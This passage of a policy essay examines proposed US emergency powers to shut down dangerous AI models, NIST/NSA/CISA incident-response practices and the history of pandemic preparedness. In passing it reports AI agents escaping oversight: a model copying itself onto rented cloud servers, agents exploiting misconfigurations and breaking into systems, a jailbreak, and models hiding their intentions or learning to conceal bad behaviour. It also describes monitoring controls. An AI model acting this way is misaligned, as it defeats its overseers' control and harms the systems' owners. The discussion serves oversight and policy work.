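The June case involved misuse. Researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards, and the model did what they asked. Nobody died, and the model did not resist a shutdown or hide from its monitors. DHS could perhaps argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but on that reading almost every jailbreak would justify an order. Without that reading, the government would need another power to deal with models that are dangerous because of how people use them.

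The bill would also fail in the example from the first section, in which a model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. The Secretary may give orders to "the covered entity at issue", which would normally be the developer. By then the developer may not control the computers running the model, and the bill does not clearly give the Secretary power over the cloud company that does.

### Where the bill stands

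The bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. If Congress doesn't, he would have to reintroduce it.

Its prospects may be better in the new Congress. House Democrats elected Lieu as their caucus chair on 18 November. After the midterm elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Those majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

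A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress could pass both bills, since the FRONTIER Act deals mainly with oversight and the other with emergencies, but someone would have to reconcile their incident reporting rules.

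Diplomacy is a further obstacle. Politico cited a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch" after the restrictions on new models. A statute with that name would make their job harder, although foreign governments might prefer published conditions to another private letter.

### The ten practices of October 2026

While Congress debated new powers, NIST, the NSA and CISA published advice on 16 October. It lists ten "key practices" for preparing for and responding to incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI agents.

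The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier US documents used "artificial intelligence". President Trump ordered the change on 29 September in *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order defines SI using the existing statutory definition of AI (text printed in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, Hindustan Times), so the term covers ordinary AI systems and does not imply that they are smarter than people. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

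An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures for defining the agents' task or keeping it under human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident but did not become one. The National Law Review distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes both.

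"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker directed. If an agent obeys commands hidden in a web page, for example, the agencies treat its action as instructed. The definition does not exempt testing, so the Hugging Face attack would meet it.

| Stage | Practices | Examples of what a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Staff and organisational readiness | Give agents only the access that a task needs; run drills; start only when senior leaders accept the risk |
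| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Plant decoys that expose an agent outside its boundary; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Collecting evidence<br>6. Stopping the activity | Preserve weights and records; stop the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | Rebuild from clean copies; replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
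| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying the government<br>10. Informing the public | Share timelines with victims; send incident and near-miss details to CAISSI and the NSA |

The agencies advise developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Developers should therefore plan for some of their own controls to fail.

The recovery practice also addresses the risk that a model may learn from an incident during training, a problem that ordinary computer security does not have. A careless repair could reinforce the bad behaviour or teach the model to hide it, so developers should design recovery procedures that do neither.

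All ten practices are voluntary, and the agencies do not penalise developers that ignore them. They are intended for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which could give them some force in lawsuits, contracts and insurance. They are what the first section calls an incident response playbook, written for companies, and do not settle which official should act, or on what authority, when a company's response fails.

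Near-miss reporting probably matters most for government planning. Officials who hear only about successful escapes will learn about a weakness after it has already harmed someone. But reporting near-misses is voluntary, and a company that reports one gives officials a reason to restrict it. Anthropic's experience in June would not encourage companies to report them.

Notification delays have already been long. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened, and that a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. About half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises NIST's practices for leaving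 out victims. This is partly unfair, because developers are supposed to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromises. However, the practices do not explain how a hospital or ministry should defend itself against someone else's agent, and they leave it to developers to discover incidents.

NIST intends to update its general incident-response guidance and may add a section on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in the workshop behind the plan warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. If they are right, developers need authority to stop an agent automatically, and government decisions will usually come after the first containment step.

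### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The group coordinates federal AI policy and has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play.

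Part of the Force's mandate is to examine how companies now report AI-related breaches, hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better using existing authorities, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The reference to existing authorities suggests the administration is not primarily looking for a new shutdown power. Since those authorities fitted the June case poorly and were of little use in July, the Force may find that it cannot improve the response much without Congress.

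Clayton has gone furthest in calling for incident reporting. In an interview on 17 October, he called for a timely and comprehensive process for companies and agencies to identify harms and coordinate their responses. The task force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). Clayton cited Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites.

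Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and repair their systems. That instruction was an informal version of an emergency order, and it apparently worked because the company cooperated. As of early December, mandatory reporting is still under consideration, and the Force has about two months left to deliver its recommendations.

### State reporting rules and governors' powers

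California's SB 53 already requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of the law's incident categories require physical harm, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. The law also doesn't give the office the power to shut down a model.

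New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in incident reporting and several other areas, according to Broadband Breakfast. Trahan has since outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws. Until Congress acts, state reports are the main mandatory source of information about AI safety incidents in the United States. A federal law that ended them before its own reporting system worked would leave officials with less warning.

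Governors have emergency powers much broader than these reporting laws. Many state emergency statutes define a disaster as any natural or "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring an emergency, a governor can often suspend regulatory statutes, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Legislators wrote these statutes for floods, fires and enemy attacks. A governor could probably use one after an AI system disabled a regional power grid, and might try to use one against a data centre before anything had happened. A governor's orders apply only within the state, so most governors could do little about a model running on computers elsewhere.

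### The case for limits

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in an October 2026 article that fear of AI could make officials treat emergency powers as normal before there is an emergency. It cited a poll in which 17 percent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 percent thought this significantly or moderately likely. Officials under such pressure may want to be seen to act. Cato accepts that AI could cause a real emergency and that governors may have to respond quickly, but it objects to powers with vague conditions and no time limit.

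Cato draws its evidence from COVID-19. During the pandemic, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania voters amended the state constitution so that an emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Both limits came after governors had used the powers, when it was hard to separate opinions about the rule from opinions about the governor. Cato wants legislatures to set limits on AI emergency powers before anyone is defending a particular emergency declaration.

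It proposes that an emergency declaration require verifiable findings from a technical body independent of the company involved, because a developer's private warning or a spike in public anxiety is not enough. The declaration would lapse within a short window, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it. Approval would last for a fixed period, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would list which emergency tools apply to AI and leave out the most sweeping ones. A governor could still act in the first hours under all of these rules.

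The argument for a clear shutdown authority is that without one, officials in a hurry will improvise with whatever law is available, as Commerce did in June, and that law's limits will have been written for a different problem. Lieu wants the government to have "the clear authority and process" to shut down a dangerous model. A statute can specify the decision-maker, the available measures and the right to appeal. It also tells developers in advance what they must be able to do, which an emergency declaration cannot do.

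His office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to have a shutdown capability. Voters who support that requirement may still disagree about whether a cabinet secretary should be able to order a shutdown.

A law can give officials clear shutdown authority and set strict limits on it, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Their disagreement over whether having the power makes officials more likely to use it too soon is harder to resolve. The example in the first section suggests that even a modest temptation to act early could cancel the benefit of preparing for an unlikely threat. A narrow statute reduces that danger only if its limits apply from the first order.

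### How the bill measures up

Cato wrote its limits for governors, but they are also a reasonable test for a federal power. The Kill Switch Act meets them best on scope. An order goes to one company, concerns its AI system, and must be proportionate. The Act does not let the Secretary suspend unrelated laws or seize a data centre. The list of measures is open-ended, since an order "may include" the named actions, but the proportionality requirement gives a court a limit to enforce.

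Only part of the bill's trigger is straightforward to verify. Investigators can count deaths and estimate economic damage, but it is much harder to establish whether a model concealed an "intention", which has to be inferred from its behaviour. The bill also lets DHS decide for itself whether the trigger has been met. Consultation with the Commerce Secretary might bring in CAISSI's testers, but the bill does not require a test. In June, officials relied on one company's report about another's product, and they could do so again under this bill.

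The bill requires DHS to report to Congress on every order, but it sets no deadline for the report and does not require Congress to approve orders by vote.

The bill's clearest failure is that it sets no end date for an order. The appeal process does not make up for this, because a company has to request reconsideration within 48 hours. Anthropic and the government took 18 days to agree on the terms under which Commerce lifted its controls. A company that took that long to repair its model would miss the deadline to petition the Secretary. It could still go to court within 60 days, but judges would review the original order, while the company's main argument would be that circumstances had changed since then.

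An automatic 14-day limit is risky because an order may contain a system without neutralising it, a distinction Gruetzemacher draws. If the order lapses because Congress is in recess or cannot agree, the company could restart a system that nobody has repaired. One compromise would let the Secretary renew an order every 14 days on new evidence from CAISSI, give the company the right to present its repairs each time, and require a vote of Congress after 60 days. If Congress did not vote, the order would end, but the company would still have to show that its containment worked before restarting the model.

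## The 1976 US swine flu vaccination campaign

In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the country's whole population against a strain of influenza that was found to spread between people at only one army camp. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine before officials suspended the campaign over a rare side effect. Like the shutdown orders in the Kill Switch Act, the campaign had no date on which someone had to review the evidence and decide whether to continue.

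Joseph Califano, who took over the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) in January 1977, asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to draw lessons from the episode for officials in his position. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they reconstructed the decisions from files, press accounts and interviews.

### From Fort Dix to the White House

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey came down with a respiratory illness. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified swine flu in four men, including the one who died. Investigators counted 13 sick men, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected up to 500 recruits. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a later account by the head of the federal infectious disease institute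 at the time, gives the number infected as about 200.

Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies to the new virus, and the leading specialists assumed that a change this large would lead to a pandemic. By early March, however, nobody had found human-to-human spread outside Fort Dix, where an ordinary strain called Victoria had displaced the new one.

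CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them put the probability of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 percent, though the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. They did not share these figures because they saw them as personal judgement rather than science. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that CDC should plan how to give it. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point CDC would stop preparing to immunise everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

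CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote the memo on which President Ford based his decision. Sencer warned of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and wrote that the government had to decide "go or no go" within two weeks, because manufacturers had to order the eggs in which they grow vaccine. He recommended immunising 213 million people in three months, at a cost of $134 million. After Sencer briefed him, the HEW secretary, David Mathews, put the threat more strongly, writing to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill one million Americans.

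When Mathews asked for the probability, a deputy told him it was unknown. Mathews concluded that no politician could refuse. One of Ford's aides thought the memo would leak if the president turned it down, and called it "a gun to our head". On 24 March Ford met a group of experts that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the two polio vaccines. Everyone raised a hand for the programme, and nobody spoke when Ford asked for objections. Alexander was not invited. Ford announced the campaign that afternoon.

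### Liability, side effects and suspension

Congress provided the money within weeks, but nobody had settled who would pay if the vaccine injured people. In 1974 an appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award against the manufacturer Wyeth, ruling that the company had not adequately warned the family of an infant who caught polio after vaccination. CDC staff drafted a proposal for federal protection of manufacturers in January 1976, just before the Fort Dix outbreak, but it stalled inside HEW.

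The department's lawyers spent the spring trying to solve the problem by contract, without talking to the insurers. On 25 June the insurers' trade association told officials that no company would cover the manufacturers. The insurers worried most about the cost of handling an unknown number of claims, including baseless ones. The manufacturers kept making vaccine in bulk but refused to bottle it.

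Congress had little sympathy for either industry until the beginning of August, when a mysterious illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. CDC ruled out swine flu within days, but by then the alarm had revived the legislation, and Ford signed it on 12 August. Anyone injured by the vaccine would claim against the federal government, which could then try to recover the money from others. The law took effect with the new fiscal year on 1 October, so vaccinations began that day instead of in July.

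By then, field trials had shown that a single dose either failed to protect children or caused many reactions, including high fevers. When CDC's advisers recommended in November that children get two doses, there was enough suitable vaccine for about one child in twelve.

In mid-October three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic. Nine states briefly stopped vaccinating, but laboratory tests cleared the vaccine. A real risk emerged in November, when a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses and sometimes kills. Other cases followed. Estimates from January 1977 put vaccinated people's risk at eleven times the normal rate, or about 1 case per 105,000 people vaccinated and 1 death per 2 million. For 40 million people, that is roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

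Officials suspended the campaign on 16 December because they could not ask people to consent to a risk that nobody had yet measured, and there was no epidemic to justify taking it. One man in Missouri had caught swine flu that autumn, but as far as investigators could tell, he did not pass it on.

### Two decisions in one

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise Sencer for combining two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers needed to know in March whether to produce the vaccine, but the decision to vaccinate could have waited for months, as they argue in *Reflections*, the study's closing chapter. Because Sencer tied the two together, everyone from him to the president had two weeks to examine the largest immunisation programme in US history. At least one senior budget official saw combining the decisions as efficient, since it saved the president from deciding twice.

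The plan also had no fixed point for reviewing the evidence. Officials reconsidered the programme in June and July, but neither occasion worked as a review. In June Sabin, who had backed Ford in March, argued for holding the vaccine until the virus reappeared. State officials replied that their plans had gone too far to change. In July Ford asked whether anything had changed since March. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists had become less worried with each week that passed without a case, but calling the probability "unknown" did not reflect this.

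The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended formal review points for any programme based on very limited data. Neustadt and Fineberg thought review dates alone would not be enough. They wanted officials to publish the assumptions behind each decision and to settle beforehand what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead. Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to state probabilities, but Neustadt and Fineberg thought experts ideally should, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why.

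Alexander, Sabin, and Neustadt and Fineberg all proposed parts of an alternative. Put together, it might have run like this:

- **March.** The government orders vaccine for everyone, pays the states to plan their clinics and sends Congress a liability bill.
- **June.** Officials review the field trials and decide what to do about children.
- **September.** They review the worldwide search for cases, including the southern hemisphere's winter. If nobody has found another outbreak, the vaccine stays in storage.
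- **Trigger.** A verified second outbreak of a stated size starts vaccination, with no new decision by the president. Alexander imagined an outbreak in Denver prompting the immunisation of Seattle.

Some places did a version of this on their own. New York City drew up a plan, took the federal money and put off aggressive vaccination until there were signs of a pandemic. Califano also used stored vaccine this way in February 1977. After Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home, he released doses that protected against both Victoria and swine flu, for high-risk people only.

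### Applying the threshold model

The sources supply some of the figures that the threshold model from the first section needs, but Ford had only a few of them.

| Quantity | Figure | What officials had in March 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a pandemic ($p$) | 2 to 20 percent | Advisers had it in their heads; Ford heard "unknown" |
| Loss ($L$) | Over 60,000 US deaths in 1957; about 500,000 in 1918 | The 1918 toll, but no way to tell how severe this virus would be |
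| Cost of vaccinating ($C$) | $134 million, of which $100 million was for vaccine; 1 death per 2 million people | The money only |
| Extra share of deaths averted by vaccinating before an outbreak ($e-d$) | No estimate | An argument that flu would outrun the clinics |

Suppose the pandemic would have been as deadly as the one in 1957, and count only deaths. At the January 1977 rate, vaccinating 200 million people would kill about 100. If early vaccination prevented an extra 30 percent of the pandemic's 60,000 deaths, compared with releasing a stockpile after an outbreak, the threshold would be

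$$p^* = \frac{100}{0.3 \times 60{,}000 + 100} \approx 0.6\%.$$

If the extra share were only 5 percent, the threshold would be about 3 percent. Both shares are invented, but they suggest that even an adviser who put the risk at 2 percent could reasonably have favoured early vaccination, unless a stockpile would have worked almost as well. The calculation leaves out financial costs, about 1,800 non-fatal cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and the loss of staff from other health programmes, which would raise the threshold.

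This comparison applies to a government that already has vaccine. In March there was none, and nobody expected to use any before July. As long as preparations went ahead, committing in March would have saved no more lives than deciding in July. In the model, $e$ and $d$ are then equal and the threshold is 100 percent, so only certainty would justify committing early. States may also prepare harder for a campaign they know will happen, which is a benefit of early commitment that the model leaves out. CDC did worry that commitment to a standby programme would fade.

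### Was it a bad decision?

The officials had good reasons to fear a pandemic. Cooper's father, a doctor, had told him ghastly stories about the 1918 pandemic. In the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, vaccine had reached Americans too late, and this time there seemed to be enough warning to do better. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, a later review, supports the view that the evidence in March did not favor either outcome, since nobody had seen an outbreak like the one at Fort Dix before. If a pandemic had come while the vaccine was still in storage, the public would hardly have accepted low odds as an excuse.

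All this justifies making the vaccine. The case for giving it to people before a second outbreak depends mostly on how fast clinics could have worked. CDC argued in June that a pandemic strain would be widespread in less than two months, while vaccination would take two to three months and each person would need another two weeks to develop immunity. Neustadt and Fineberg question some of CDC's assumptions, such as that clinics would close on Sundays. Several sceptical state officials told them that they could have planned and finished the vaccinations within two months.

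The campaign's record supports CDC on this point. In the second week of November, the busiest for which Neustadt and Fineberg give a figure, clinics vaccinated 6.4 million people. At that pace, vaccinating 200 million people would take 31 weeks. Visible deaths from swine flu would certainly have brought in more patients and volunteers, but the clinics would have needed to work almost four times as fast to finish in two months. Stockpiled vaccine would probably have reached the first cities too late, though it could have protected places that the virus reached later and reduced any second wave. Thirty years later, Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006).

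The quality of Ford's decision does not depend on whether a pandemic occurred. At odds of 2 to 20 percent, even a perfect decision to prepare would have looked unnecessary at least four times out of five. If a pandemic had occurred, the vaccine could have come too late, since the deadly phase in 1918 began in August and nobody outside the trials was vaccinated before October 1976. Most children would have had no protection regardless of timing.

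The side effect was also partly a matter of luck. The head of the CDC's surveillance system expected some neurological complications but could not tell how common they would be. But officials could have decided in advance how to respond if one appeared.

The government was right to order the vaccine. Promising in March to vaccinate everyone was a mistake given what was known at the time, because the promise gained almost nothing and made the campaign harder to stop. The decision to start vaccinating in October is harder to judge, because it depends on how far the odds of a pandemic had fallen by then, and nobody had recorded an estimate.

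### Trust and policy afterwards

The campaign damaged CDC's standing in Washington. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists regarded as above suspicion. In February 1977 Califano announced he would replace Sencer, and three months later he chose a successor. A year later, members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a new flu programme "from the same folks who brought us swine flu".

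The evidence about the wider public is weak. A Gallup poll in August 1976 found that 93 percent of Americans had heard of the campaign and about half intended to get a shot, a share that gradually fell in later polls. But people may decline a vaccine because the disease is not spreading, without distrusting anyone. In a November poll, more than half of unvaccinated New Yorkers thought the shot unnecessary. Neustadt and Fineberg admitted that nobody had good information, but guessed that the effect on the general public was small and might even prove positive, because millions had heard of flu shots for the first time.

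Later doubts about flu vaccines may not stem from the 1976 campaign. *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (Gerwin, 2012) found that during the 2009 pandemic the government's messages, the press coverage and the public's view of the vaccine did not match, despite careful attention to the lessons of 1976. This mismatch could have arisen without any memory of the earlier campaign.

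The campaign's effects on policy are easier to trace. Before 1976, US health officials mostly planned for a pandemic after a new virus was detected, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. In late 1977, staff from CDC and two other federal health agencies formed a working group to plan ahead. When a strain known as Russian flu reached the United States in January 1978, Califano backed federal money for about 30 million doses for high-risk people only. The experience of 1976 probably encouraged this caution, but Russian flu also resembled a mild virus from the 1950s, so a smaller programme made sense anyway.

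In November 1977 HEW completed its first thorough analysis of the options for handling liability, but Califano sent it to Congress without a recommendation. In March 1978 there was still no permanent law, and a government that wanted to vaccinate everyone would have had to start the same negotiation again.

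## British and American pandemic plans before COVID-19

When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, British officials had already drafted an emergency pandemic law, and they had a national strategy and the lessons of a large exercise. The draft became the basis of an Act of Parliament within weeks, but ministers dropped the strategy almost at once, and the government had not finished acting on most of the lessons.

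### A strategy for coping

Britain's Department of Health published its influenza pandemic strategy in November 2011, after a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Planners assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5 percent of those might die. For the population of 2020, this meant up to 837,500 deaths, according to *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into COVID-19. The stated aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

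The strategy offered few ways to prevent those deaths. It described containing a new virus as almost certainly impossible, and local measures as unreliable even for buying time. Healthy people were to carry on with normal life for as long as possible. The government would rely on people to follow its advice voluntarily, using legal compulsion only as a last resort, and there was no plan for a lockdown.

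This view was defensible for a fast-moving influenza, but officials applied it much more widely. They described the approach as "ready for flu, ready for anything", and the strategy named SARS, a coronavirus disease, as one its plans could be adapted for. The health service in England had a separate programme for rare, deadly infections such as Ebola. It used testing, contact tracing and isolation for a few hundred cases at most, and nobody had planned for a disease that would require those methods nationwide.

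The British Treasury had not planned for a lockdown. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he knew of no Western treasury that had planned for a whole population staying at home for months. A senior Treasury official said it would be impossible to write detailed plans for every contingency. Baroness Hallett, the inquiry's chair, concluded that the Treasury could at least have listed the main economic options for different kinds of pandemic.

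Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that the strategy needed a "refresh", but no revision followed. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, later suggested that such documents should carry an expiry date, so that someone would have to decide whether they were still valid.

### Exercise Cygnus

The main test of the British plans was Exercise Cygnus, held from 18 to 20 October 2016. Over 950 people took part, according to the official report, Public Health England's *Annex B*. They came from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, the health service, six prisons and eight of the country's 42 local resilience forums, in which councils, emergency services and hospitals plan together.

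Most participants stayed at their usual workplaces and communicated by phone, email and real-time meetings. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee, two of them with ministers. The scenario was an influenza pandemic in its seventh week that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine but had not yet received it.

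Exercise Cygnus began in week seven of the simulated outbreak, so participants did not rehearse the earlier period, when Britain might still have stopped it. The government later confirmed that rehearsing that period was outside the exercise's purpose. Cygnus therefore tested how well the country could carry out the 2011 strategy, but not whether the strategy had the right aim.

The results were poor even by that standard. Public Health England judged the command structures sound, but found the country's plans and capability "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". There was no overview of the many plans, and some that the 2011 strategy mentioned no longer existed. Some organisations had no written plans and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 pandemic. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted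 that the care system could look after them. Participants considered mass burials and rationing treatment with little thought for how the public would react.

The report contained 22 lessons. In March 2017 the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on them by early 2018. Three other topics had come up at the ministerial meeting that led to the board, but the board's work plan left them out: restrictions on the movement of non-essential workers, other types of pandemic, and more radical ways of controlling transmission.

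The ministerial committee never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, testified that he had found the board reassuring because it was "a resourced structure to make it happen".

In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. That October, a minister told Parliament that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each (Parallel Parliament, 2020). Both statements can be true, since the government could have acted on a recommendation without completing it.

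Brexit explains only part of the delay, because the board had missed its first deadline before the no-deal work took priority. The no-deal work also helped the pandemic response in some ways. It increased stocks of critical medicines and, according to the minister Oliver Dowden, provided about 15,000 extra staff whom departments could redeploy. Still, Hallett found that the system could prepare for one emergency only by stopping work on another.

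### From draft bill to Coronavirus Act

Officials finished some of the work, including the pandemic influenza bill. The Cygnus report had recommended identifying legal restrictions that would hinder the response to a pandemic and preparing legislation to lift them, which officials could tailor to the actual event.

Edward Argar, a health minister, described three and a half weeks of "very intense work" on tailoring the bill, according to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19* (2020). The bill was 329 pages long, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2020). The government introduced it on 19 March, the House of Commons passed it in one day, and it became law on 25 March, after four sitting days.

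Jeff King, a law professor who helped the House of Lords examine the bill, told the same committee's *Coronavirus Act—Two Years On* (2022) inquiry that some of the Act came from the post-Cygnus draft. The parts most likely to have come from that draft are those recommended as a result of the exercise, such as provisions to enlarge the health workforce and relax duties on front-line services. The clause behind the furlough scheme, which King credited with funding 11 million jobs, was almost certainly new, since the Treasury had no plan for such a scheme. The Act also postponed local elections and gave Scotland and Northern Ireland powers to make public health regulations.

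Having a draft bill probably saved weeks, though nobody knows how long officials would have needed to write one from scratch. The government closed shops and kept people at home under a 1984 public health law, which Parliament had updated in 2008 after SARS, rather than under the Coronavirus Act. It announced the first lockdown on 23 March, before the Act had passed. By the time the Act became law, ministers had made nine sets of coronavirus regulations under older powers, according to Sinclair (2020).

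Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told the committee in January 2022 that ministers had made 565 statutory instruments, or regulations, connected with the pandemic. Only 27 used powers in the Coronavirus Act, and three of those only ended some of its provisions. The count understates the Act's effect, since its furlough power alone affected millions of people. Even so, the Act mattered less to the control of the virus than an existing law that Parliament had updated 12 years earlier.

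### Scrutiny after the fact

Stephen Laws, the government's former chief legislative drafter, described emergency legislation as a trade in which Parliament gives up proper scrutiny at the start and holds the government to account later. Critics of the Coronavirus Act thought Parliament got too little accountability in return.

The Act's temporary provisions would expire after two years. Every six months the Commons could vote to end them early, but only all together. An MP who objected to a detention power would have had to vote against the sick pay and health staffing provisions too. Fox said a 90-minute debate on such a choice was arguably inadequate, and that the Act should have lasted six months to a year at most. King wanted votes every three months on separate parts of the Act.

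King found that parliamentary oversight in Britain was weaker than in some countries and stronger than in others. France at first required a new act of its legislature every month to continue the emergency, Norway's fast-tracked law lapsed after two months, and New Zealand's parliament voted every 90 days. But Britain's Parliament had a say over individual COVID-19 regulations, unlike the parliaments of 23 of the 38 countries and territories in his survey.

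The Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law objected to another clause that let ministers extend the law first and seek Parliament's approval within 40 days. William Wragg, who chaired the Commons committee, complained that MPs never got the substantive debate the government had promised on the Act's provisions, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act*.

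His committee thought that ministers could have used the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general emergency law, as a stop-gap while Parliament examined the bill properly. The government argued that using the Act would have invited legal challenges. The Institute for Government, in *The Coronavirus Bill*, pointed out that emergency regulations would have given MPs less chance to propose changes than a bill did. Regulations under the Act also need frequent renewal. King considered monthly renewal of the main powers untenable, but that objection is weaker if the Act is used for only a few weeks.

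Ministers could have got more scrutiny more simply by sending the draft bill to a parliamentary committee in 2019, since it was complete before the pandemic began. MPs could then have debated sunset clauses and separate votes without a deadline, and in March 2020 they would have had to examine only what was new. A government that keeps a draft AI emergency bill could do the same, although it might have to keep parts secret if they revealed how to evade a shutdown.

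### The wrong pandemic or the wrong aim

Hallett concluded in July 2024 that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She accepted that influenza, still the largest predictable threat, deserved priority, but she criticised the UK for focusing on it to the exclusion of other threats. SARS had spread to several countries in 2003, and MERS, another coronavirus disease, had caused a major hospital outbreak in South Korea in 2015.

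Hancock told the inquiry that planning for the wrong pathogen was a smaller error than the doctrine of dealing with a disaster instead of preventing it. He had an interest in blaming the doctrine, since he had inherited the strategy as health secretary and left it in place for 18 months, but the history of Cygnus supports him. The exercise's scenario began after containment had failed, and the board set up afterwards worked on excess deaths, the triage of patients and staff absence. An influenza strategy that seriously considered slowing transmission would have left Britain with equipment and procedures useful against a coronavirus.

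The focus on influenza made the doctrine harder to question. In 2016, officials also ran Exercise Alice, which dealt with a high-consequence infectious disease. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or its public health agency looked at Alice and Cygnus together and asked how Britain might halt a new disease with pandemic potential. The association that represents local councils learned of Alice only in 2022. Its chief executive said knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

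When the pandemic came, the government had to build mass testing and contact tracing from scratch. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that lockdown was improvised, with no guidelines on when to use it or what it should achieve. Hallett argues that investing in testing and tracing beforehand would clearly have been worthwhile, because the pandemic cost the government an estimated £376 billion or more. This argument relies on hindsight, since the government would have had to make the investment without knowing whether a pandemic would come. Even without hindsight, the case for investing is strong, because the government had ranked a pandemic at the top of its risk registers for a decade and a testing system that can expand is useful against many diseases.

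Several officials concluded that they had relied too much on plans and should build flexible capabilities instead. The inquiry largely agreed, but also wanted a strategy that sets out possible measures in advance, with their costs and side effects, for diseases of different severity. Capabilities alone would not have been enough for ministers to judge when a lockdown was proportionate.

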